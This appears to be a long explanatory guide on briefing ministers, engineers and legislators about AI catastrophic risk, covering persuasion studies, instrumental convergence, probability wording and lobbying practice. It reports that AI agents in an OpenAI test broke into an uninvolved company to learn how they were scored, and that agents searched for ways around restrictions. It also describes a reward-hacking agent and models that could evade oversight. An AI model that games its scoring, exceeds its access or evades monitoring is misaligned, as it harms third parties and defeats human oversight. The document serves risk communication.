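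The average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer as before, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The two groups had started from similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more.

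The audience was self-selected, and there was no control group to show how answers would have changed without the talk. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. Participants chose from seven ranges, so the averages are approximate. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments. The experts may instead have already heard the arguments, but two people are too few to support either explanation.

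Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most. This may not be a lasting success for the briefer, because someone who becomes much surer after an hour with one speaker could be swayed just as easily by the next.

A less formal test found much smaller changes. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts surveyed about 570 Americans across four polls. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, saw one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main poll of 500, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged.

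Counterarguments had a surprisingly large effect. In the first poll, which listed them under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and only seven raised it. After the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. Readers of the poll got no replies to the counterarguments, whereas at Harvard, Soares could answer each objection Kestin raised. A minister will hear objections from somebody else anyway, so a briefer should raise the main one and answer it, though neither study compared answered objections with unanswered ones.

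The AI Impacts poll is also weak evidence about which causes to describe. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates more than arguments about AI as a new and competing agent. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. Participants read that experts give extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, and some may have found this reassuring, since the median participant had started at 11%. With only about 45 people per argument, the ranking could easily change in another poll. Participants' ratings of how "compelling" the arguments were are not very reliable either, since a control argument, that AI might contribute a lot to making music, came third.

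### Why the studies do not contradict each other

Suppose a voter reads that AI could wipe out humanity, and she raises her estimate of the chance from 2% to 4%. She is still more worried about the chatbot her son uses, and the only petition she would sign is about children. If a pollster asks whether a federal agency should regulate AI, she says yes, but she may have thought so before she read the warning. Reading it changed her estimate, but not her main worry or her willingness to act.

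She would fit every result above. Hoes and Gilardi mainly measured what people believed AI could do and how likely and serious the results would be. Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages head to head, asking which would make people act. Johanna measured perceived risk and support for rules separately, and the frightening article did not have the same advantage on both. The Harvard survey measured estimates and agreement that the risk should be a global priority. That agreement was already 93% before anybody spoke.

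A briefer has to know what they want the listener to do differently. If a minister already accepts the danger but doubts that any law would help, a more frightening account is likely to waste the meeting. Explaining how a particular rule would have prevented a particular accident would be more useful. A campaign that needs thousands of letters to Congress may get more of them by talking about harm to children than about extinction, but it should then ask for a law that protects children.

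### Engineers who see AI as a tool

Technical listeners often know far more than the briefer about how AI works, but may know little about the arguments for catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

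The camps had more in common than these descriptions suggest. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's abstract gives 78%), although 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Some must have believed both, which is reasonable, since an engineer can think the loudest warnings are exaggerated and still want somebody to work on the problem.

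Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that others overstate the risks. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

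That may be too hopeful. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample, mostly from a fellowship Field took part in, were both well read on the subject and very worried, which may explain some of the correlation.

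Field also randomly gave each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was, for comparison, an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's views. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so it could have missed a moderate effect. About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and they may have been unusually interested in safety.

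A briefer gains little by teaching engineers AI safety terms. Most of them did not know the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. It is better to explain the mechanism using a system they know.

### Instrumental convergence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent with a goal for next year will usually be better able to achieve it if it still exists then. This gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. In his slides *AI: The Story So Far*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which would be hard to do once it had been switched off. Money, computing power and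 information can also be useful for many different final goals.

Suppose an agent that stays on can bring about any one of three outcomes, while switching it off leads to a fourth. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to serve that goal best, so there is a 75% chance that the agent does better by staying on.

Real developers do not choose goals at random, so this is not a forecast. Instrumental convergence also predicts less than it first seems to. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the idea, using a mathematical model of agents that always choose whatever best serves their goals. But it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. If one choice lets it reach outcomes A or B and another lets it reach C or D, instrumental convergence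 does not predict which it will take. Tarsney finds the prediction more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may not pursue everything it would find useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, and would care so little about the consequences that they would accept disempowering humanity to get it. He argues that the leading arguments do not establish this.

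Supporters of those arguments point to systems that learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. Thorstad replies that many such cases involve very simple systems, and that modern language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

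A model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a long task. About a month after Thorstad's paper, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, mainly for information that would help them get a high score. The attack is evidence against the hope that understanding people's values will be enough to restrain an agent. It does not show that agents would seek power over humanity, so Thorstad's objection to that larger claim still stands.

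An engineer should hear the modest claim that an agent working towards a goal may treat a password, a monitor or an off switch as an obstacle. The engineer can test this on the company's own system without having to believe that the agent is conscious or afraid of death.

### Answering common objections

Field also measured how many experts held some of the usual objections. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

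| Objection | Experts who agreed | What to explain | What the objection gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | Serious accidents do not require AGI. Agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. | The damage so far has been limited. |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | The user's task gives the system a goal, and it can do harm while carrying out the task. | The system need not want anything for itself. |
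| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Somebody has to notice in time. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. | OpenAI did stop the tests once it found out. |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | A small chance can justify precautions if the harm is large enough. Ask what estimate the person has in mind. | Experts disagree widely, so some estimates must be too high. |

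Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, so someone who opens a briefing by defending safety research may be answering an objection that few of the listeners hold.

To people who think it is too soon to worry about AI, Russell asks when they would start worrying about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066. This works on someone who accepts that AGI is coming. An engineer who thinks current methods will never produce it will be more interested in what current agents have done. When people say "we can just switch it off", Russell answers that a superintelligent system would have thought of that too. But people who see AI as a tool doubt that such a system will exist, so the answer relies on a premise they don't share.

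Russell's proposed solution may interest engineers more than his retorts. He suggests building a robot that is uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. If a person reaches for the off switch, the robot then has reason to think that being switched off would be better for people, and so has reason to allow it.

### One risk explained to three people

Suppose a briefer wants to explain the risk that AI agents will break into other organisations' computers. The listeners are an engineer at an AI company, a finance minister and an aide to a legislator who is drafting a law on reporting AI incidents. The briefer uses what Wijk and colleagues found about the agents' motives and what OpenAI has said about its monitoring.

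For the engineer:

> In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Nobody had told them to. They were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, and Hugging Face's access controls were an obstacle. OpenAI had software to monitor the agents' written reasoning but did not run it on this test. It estimates that its monitoring, which it has since improved, would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. Agents doing other work might also break into systems, and nobody knows how often. Which of our own tests run without monitoring, and what could the agents in them reach?

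For the finance minister:

> In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, AI agents (systems that act on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Nobody had told them to break in. They were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI had software to monitor the agents' written reasoning but did not run it on this test. It estimates that its monitoring, which it has since improved, would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. A company that leaves it off saves that computing power, while outsiders bear some of the risk. Agents doing other work might also break into systems, and nobody knows how often. If they broke into a bank, who would pay for the damage?

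For the legislator's aide:

> Your bill's definition of a reportable incident should include break-ins by AI agents during a company's own tests, even if nobody is hurt. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Nobody had told them to, and they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI had software to monitor the agents' written reasoning but did not run it on this test. It estimates that its monitoring, which it has since improved, would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. Agents doing other work might also break into systems, and nobody knows how often.

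The engineer's version explains how the goal led to the break-in, because an engineer can look for the same pattern in other tests. The finance minister cannot inspect an agent but can ask who pays for the damage, so that version points out the externality. The aide has a text to draft and little time, so that version starts with the question about the bill and ends with the suggested wording. Each request is for something the listener can do.

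All three versions include the facts that weaken the case. The agents were in a cybersecurity test, OpenAI has improved its monitoring since the attack, and nobody knows how often agents would do this elsewhere. The minister may not see why the first fact matters, but an adviser who later found out it had been omitted would wonder what else the briefer had left out. Ministers, aides and company staff also forward briefings to each other, so it is worth comparing the versions before sending them to check that every factual claim appears in all three.

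None of them mentions extinction, because none of the requests depends on it. If the minister asks whether such failures could end in a catastrophe, the briefer should answer honestly and say how uncertain the answer is.

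## Stating probabilities and uncertainty

A minister who accepts that AI agents can cause serious harm will probably ask how likely it is. Developers mostly answer in words rather than numbers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer, and put the risk that a model's own misbehaviour would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic later called the same kind of risk "very low but not negligible" in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

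The new rating suggests that Anthropic responds to evidence, but nobody can tell from it whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes how the August report splits the risk into factors and multiplies them, rating most of them "low", "very low" or "somewhat low". These words can't be multiplied, because a careful person might call either a 10% or a 1% chance "low", and two factors of 10% multiply to 1%, while two factors of 1% multiply to 0.01%.

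### Rewriting a vague phrase

A decision-maker needs to know what might happen, over what period and under what conditions, how likely it is, and where the estimate comes from. Suppose the safety staff at Merrow, the invented company with an agent for electricity grids, tell the board that the risk of release is "very low but not negligible". If the board asks them to be specific, they might write:

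> If Merrow releases the agent on 1 March and human operators must approve every disconnection, we think there is about a 5% chance that by 31 August it will accidentally cause a blackout that kills somebody or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Four engineers separately gave estimates from 2% to 10%. They had seen the results of 1,000 simulated runs, in which operators stopped 20 attempts to cut power to a hospital. Nobody has tested the agent in a storm.

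Everyone could agree in September whether this event had happened. It would be much harder to agree whether a model had contributed to a catastrophe, since the catastrophe might come years after the misbehaviour.

Leaving out the period can change how readers understand the estimate. If the chance stayed at 5% in every half-year, the cumulative chance would be about 10% over one year and 64% over ten. The conditions matter too, because the estimate no longer applies if Merrow lets the agent disconnect customers without approval.

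Staff who don't know the exact probability should still give a range, because "very low" is also an estimate and the board will have to guess what it means. If they can't say whether the chance is 0.1% or 20%, they should write "0.1% to 20%". The board would then know that nobody has shown the agent to be safe.

### How readers interpret words and numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very unlikely" means a chance below 10%, and "very likely" means one above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understood the words that way. They asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois what probability each of 13 sentences, mostly taken from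 an IPCC report, was meant to convey. Some volunteers had no guide to the words, some could open the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a range of numbers next to each word.

Among people who saw no numbers in the sentence, the median interpretation of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Adding numbers to the sentence lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%, and the share of interpretations outside the IPCC's definitions fell from 53% to 41%. The separate table helped only a little, so a briefer should put the number in the sentence rather than in a glossary.

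Some of the confusion may have come from the test itself. To get enough examples of "unlikely", the researchers had reworded some sentences as double negatives, such as one saying that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word, and later work found a similar pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words helped.

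Another remedy is to define probability words as people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived new definitions from American readers' usage. About 40% of British and Australian readings matched these definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most readings still didn't match, which is a good reason to give the numerical probability as well.

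Readers tend to interpret probability words as closer to 50% than the writer meant, so vague language understates likely events and overstates rare ones. If a developer tries to sound reassuring by calling a 1 in 1,000 risk "very unlikely", some readers may think the risk is 1 in 3. None of these experiments used warnings about AI, so the size of the effect could differ for them.

IPCC authors had sensible reasons for preferring words to numbers. They disagreed among themselves, and a single figure can look more precise than the evidence is. A range deals with both problems. Budescu and his colleagues found that people who saw narrower ranges were more certain about what the words meant, so a briefer can use the width of a range to show how much is known.

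### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a risk is giving the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. To get the total risk, a reader has to add the chance that it isn't:

total risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

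The American bomb project of the 1940s is a good test of this formula. Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the chance of setting fire to the atmosphere comes from an interview published in 1959, so his memory may have tidied it up. Suppose that the calculated risk was three in a million, that there was a 1% chance of a flaw in the calculation, and that a flaw would have meant a 10% risk of catastrophe:

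0.99 × 0.000003 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

The total is about 1 in 1,000, more than 300 times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the calculated figure to three in a billion would hardly change it.

The physicists did make a mistake of this kind in 1954, when the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test released 250% of the predicted energy. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Polborn explains that the designers had neglected the neutrons produced by one form of lithium in the fuel because they thought that form was relatively inert. Their model left out a whole reaction, so more careful arithmetic would not have helped.

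However, the 10% in the example is only an assumption, and the physicists had reasons to think the true figure was much lower. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it, with some margin for error. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. If a flaw in the argument meant a risk of only 1 in 10,000, the total in the example would fall to about four in a million. The total depends heavily on this number, which is the hardest to estimate, so anyone who uses the formula has to justify the value they choose.

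It is easier to estimate how often arguments go wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though many were rounding or copying mistakes. Ord and colleagues suggest separately checking the underlying theory, the model built from it and the arithmetic. An argument with a 99% chance of being right on each has about a 3% chance of being wrong somewhere.

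The formula could explain the disagreement about Merrow. Its engineers put the chance of an accident at 1%, relying on a safeguard that prevents the agent from disconnecting hospitals. If there is a 10% chance that the safeguard doesn't work as they think, and a 40% chance of an accident in that case, the total chance is 4.9%, about five times their estimate, even if they calculated the 1% correctly.

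Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any correction raises it, although they agree that in general a mistake could just as easily have made an estimate too high. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%. Someone who argues that catastrophe is 99% certain, but who admits a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 10% if it is, should give an overall estimate of about 81%.

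A second safety argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. AI developers' arguments are often less independent than that. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, many claims in Anthropic's August report depend on the claim that its models are unlikely to be able to evade its oversight. If the models can evade it, several reassuring findings fail together, because seeing no misbehaviour would no longer be good evidence that there was none.

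Outside reviewers can look for weaknesses in a developer's risk estimate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, found significant problems with the analysis and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk may still be very low, but a minister should be less confident of that than Anthropic's wording suggests.

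Making a probability estimate smaller cannot remove doubt about the argument behind it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is anywhere near reliable enough to support such a figure.

### How officials respond to uncertain evidence

Even a carefully stated estimate may not get the weight it deserves. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with 400 people, most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. In the main experiment, participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an invented school programme. They then saw invented study results that were better or worse than they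 expected, with either narrow or wide confidence intervals (ranges showing how precise a result is), and gave their probabilities again.

Participants changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad news. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the confidence intervals, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the three main analyses. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, despite knowing less about such programmes, but Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between the two groups' biases. In a simulation based on the results, a typical participant who read six studies would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, when the evidence supported 4.1. The range they were 95% sure contained the answer would be about a third too narrow.

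A minister who wants AI to succeed might treat a clean safety test the same way, though nobody has tested this. The bias can also favor bad news. The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change* describes research in which people who strongly believed in man-made climate change responded more to bad news about warming than to good news.

Sample sizes may be easier to understand than confidence intervals. In a follow-up with 877 people recruited online, Vivalt and Coville asked what participants would pay for different study results. They offered more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that contained the same information, so many had probably misunderstood the intervals. Their offers were more sensible when they saw the sample size. A briefer can therefore say that Merrow had no accidents in 1,000 runs, and explain that the true rate could still be as high as 3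 in 1,000.

Officials also struggle to account for the size of an effect. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, gave 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies descriptions of invented programmes. The programmes varied in how many people they reached, what kind of result they had and how long it lasted, and participants chose the most they would pay for each. When a programme did ten times as much good, they valued it only about twice as highly.

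Toma and Bell tried two aids. When participants saw two versions of a programme side by side, a tenfold increase in impact raised their valuation about fourfold. When they used a calculator that showed the annual cost per person helped, the same increase raised it more than threefold, though the calculator added no new facts. Officials may have good reasons to care about things other than impact, but the improvement suggests that part of the problem was that the sums were difficult. Only 13% of those invited took part, and the programmes were about benefits, so the aids may work differently for accidents.

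For Merrow's board, a briefer could compare three options side by side. Suppose that releasing the agent to a few grids would bring 500 million dollars of benefit and a fifth of the risk. The figures below are in millions of dollars, with the range from the engineers' estimates in brackets:

| | Release everywhere | Release to a few grids | Test for three months first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to Merrow and the public | 1,200 | 500 | 0 |
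| Chance of a serious accident | 5% (2% to 10%) | 1% (0.4% to 2%) | Close to 0 |
| Expected damage | 1,000 (400 to 2,000) | 200 (80 to 400) | Close to 0 |
| Benefit minus damage | 200 (−800 to 800) | 300 (100 to 420) | 0 |

The board doesn't have to settle which engineer is right, because the smaller release does better than waiting across the whole range. Releasing everywhere is worthwhile only if the chance of an accident is below 6%. A table of only the best estimates would not have shown this.

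Disappointing evidence can also make officials less willing to seek more. Briscese and List (2024) found that policymakers who learned that a programme had done worse than they hoped corrected their views, but then wanted fewer experiments. It may help to agree on the next safety test before a minister hears the results of the last one.

### Personal probabilities of doom

Journalists often ask AI experts for their "P(doom)", or personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The answers cover almost the whole scale. Field contrasts two computer scientists: Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99%, and Yann LeCun, who believes the chance is effectively zero.

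Experts who give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe may be answering different questions. Some mean human extinction, while others include a permanent loss of control that leaves everyone alive. Some consider only this century, and others all future time. They may also assume that companies carry on as they are, or allow for the chance that governments step in. Two experts who agree about the technology can give very different numbers if only one of them expects a treaty.

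Small disagreements about the steps in an argument can also produce a large disagreement about the total risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, such as whether people will be able to build powerful AI agents and whether safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones. He gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering them by ten gives 2%. Two experts' totals could therefore differ sixfold even if they never disagreed by more than 20 percentage points on any step. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%.

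Experience doesn't correct these estimates either. Weather forecasters find out every day whether it rained, but people estimating the chance of extinction get no such feedback. This is the best argument against quoting a P(doom) at all. A number sounds like a measurement, and listeners may find 25% hard to forget even after learning that it was a guess.

A minister can still learn from Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25% that someone with inside knowledge considers the danger far from negligible. The range makes it hard for Amodei to claim later that he meant a remote possibility, as he could if he had only said he was "concerned". Numbers also make it easier to notice when experts change their minds.

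A briefer who quotes a figure should say whose it is and describe the disagreement:

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In the largest survey of AI researchers, half put a similar risk at 5% or less, and some experts put it near zero. These are personal judgements, and there are no past cases to check them against.

Whether to give a probability of extinction also depends on the request. A law requiring companies to report break-ins by AI agents could be justified even if that probability were zero. A treaty to halt the most advanced AI work is much harder to justify without some estimate of the chance of the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. For a decision about the next year, forecasts of events within that year are more useful, because everyone will soon see how accurate they were.

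### Risk limits in other industries

Regulators of other dangerous industries use numerical limits on risk. In their guidance, American and European aviation regulators accept at most about a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would destroy an airliner. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. An AI executive's estimate of 10% looks unacceptably high by comparison.

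But dividing one figure by the other would be meaningless. The aviation limit applies to one type of failure, in one aircraft, for one hour. Regulators assumed that an airliner might have about 100 such types of failure, so their combined chance is about one in 10 million per hour. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could then have five accidents a year from these failures and still be within the limit. Amodei's figure is for a catastrophe that could happen only once and would kill far more people.

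Engineers can also test aircraft parts until they break, and they have records from millions of flights, while AI developers have little comparable data on each new model. Unlike aircraft parts, AI systems can also try to evade safety measures, as OpenAI's agents did when they searched for ways around their restrictions.

Even in these industries, accidents have exposed errors in the calculations. Boeing classed a malfunction of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. Such malfunctions contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. At Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone, five power reactors suffered severe core damage, while reactors worldwide have operated for roughly 20,000 years combined. That is a rate of about 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year, although not all of these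 reactors had to meet the American benchmark.

A limit on accidents at industrial sites is a closer match for AI. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating a site as intolerably dangerous if it had more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that killed 50 people or more. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a similar number of casualties. It calls a risk catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident. A briefer could ask OpenAI whether it thinks the yearly chance that its models cause an accident that kills 50 people is below 1 in 5,000. OpenAI might reasonably object that a limit for one industrial site shouldn't apply to a worldwide service, but it would then have to propose another limit. If it answers yes, the briefer should ask how it knows.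 To show this from the accident record alone, OpenAI would need about 15,000 years without such an accident. Its answer must therefore rest on an argument, and it should say how likely that argument is to be wrong.

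## Briefing decision-makers and checking what changed

Most published advice on briefing politicians about AI comes from people describing their own meetings. None of them compared the politicians they met with similar politicians they did not meet, so they cannot tell how much of what followed would have happened without the meetings.

The largest record comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings of British parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and staff alone attended the other 14. ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a public statement that cites experts' warnings of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. More than 100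 had done so by the end of the period.

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety. Two computer scientists who advised the US Senate have also written about their work there. Serena Booth worked for the Democrats on the banking committee (Booth, *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*), and Kiri Wagstaff worked for Senator Mark Kelly (Wagstaff, 2026, *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*).

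### Whom to see first

ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) recalls that looking for parliamentarians interested in AI was slow, and that writing to strangers worked better than expected. Most MPs have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so an MP who wants to learn about AI may have nobody to ask.

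Akash also started with a mass email. He mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. These meetings led to introductions to only two members of Congress. Junior staff are good to practise on. García Martínez tests new arguments on staff because they ask more questions than their bosses and are more open about what they didn't understand.

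A briefer can therefore start with an aide, fix whatever the aide found confusing, and then meet the person with the power to do what the briefing asks for. The briefer should end each meeting by asking for an introduction to a colleague. ControlAI found the first ten supporters the hardest to get, because signing felt riskier when nobody else had. The number of supporters then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began to bring in their colleagues.

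ControlAI usually sends two people to a briefing. García Martínez suggests that one can put the listener at ease while the other explains clearly. They don't have to be professional lobbyists, and some of ControlAI's best briefers have technical backgrounds. At least one should know the evidence well enough to answer an unexpected question, or to admit they can't.

### The first ten minutes

García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and a stranger from a campaign group has little authority. Instead, ControlAI's briefers hand the parliamentarian a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and company heads called reducing this risk a global priority. The parliamentarian reads the signatories' names, and the briefer then explains what worries the signatories.

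Appeals to authority did poorly with conservatives in Engagious's focus groups and with the public in the AI Impacts poll, which gives some reason to doubt this opening. Politicians may respond differently because they have to defend their positions in public and can cite a list of famous names when they do. But ControlAI held all 140 briefings before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A briefer can now open with a real incident and save the names for when the listener asks who else is worried.

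Akash began by asking staffers whether they had any questions or would prefer to hear about his work. Most wanted him to start, but he soon paused for their questions, which ranged from deepfakes to how America could regulate AI without losing to China. A briefer can learn from such questions what the office already cares about.

Listeners may also believe something that makes the briefing seem unnecessary. One parliamentarian told ControlAI that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks, because "that is what boards are for". García Martínez would ask in reply whether boards always work perfectly. It might be more useful to ask how the directors would find out about the risk, since a warning can be much weaker by the time it reaches them.

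García Martínez also recommends admitting when a question is outside the briefer's expertise and saying how certain each claim is, because parliamentarians meet confident lobbyists every day. ControlAI doesn't always follow this advice. The same article treats it as settled that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, which many experts dispute. The next expert to testify could embarrass a parliamentarian who repeated this claim as fact.

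### What to ask for, and when

García Martínez now mentions the next step much earlier in briefings, after a parliamentarian interrupted one halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" ControlAI's first briefings lasted 45 minutes. Nobody has tested how best to divide that time, but ten minutes on the danger and five on the request would leave half an hour for questions.

The practitioners differ most over what to ask for. ControlAI asks for a public signature because it believes a problem must become common knowledge before anyone will solve it. Akash went to Washington partly to learn what staff thought, and many of them asked whether he had draft legislation. He had none, as he was working on a response to a government consultation that grew to more than 20 pages. He later wished he had brought a short draft bill and a one-page summary from the start. Wagstaff also recommends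 a single page, ideally delivered in person.

Booth's examples show what a precise request looks like, though she gives no advice on running a meeting. She calls it a misconception that AI is largely unregulated. For example, a 1974 law requires American lenders to explain why they refused a loan, and she argues that this effectively rules out some kinds of AI, because nobody can explain their decisions well enough. But two of the country's seven financial regulators lack the power to examine and regulate the technology companies that supply the firms they oversee. Booth proposes giving that power to the one that oversees mortgages. That request, unlike a request to "regulate AI", is specific enough for an aide to start drafting the same afternoon.

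These requests suit different purposes. In Britain the government controls most of Parliament's time, so a long list of supporters can help persuade ministers that a bill would be popular. In Congress, individual members and committees write bills, and a few well-placed allies can matter more. Akash thought most of his trip's value came from finding about four staffers who cared a great deal about extinction and could help with legislation. About 10% of the offices he visited were considering introducing or helping to lead a bill on AI. Many other staffers shared his concern and were glad somebody else was working on it.

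They also differ about the message. Akash listed loss of control among other dangers and seldom dwelt on it, which he came to regret. García Martínez insists on giving every party the same message, because politicians compare notes and will stop trusting anyone who tells them different things. In a later review of his own advice, Akash recommends appealing to American interests when briefing American officials. A briefer can do this honestly by changing the reason to care but not the facts. Neither found that a politician's party reliably predicted how a meeting would go. Akash's four allies were three Democrats and a Republican, which is too few to show a pattern.

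### Following up, and what a refusal means

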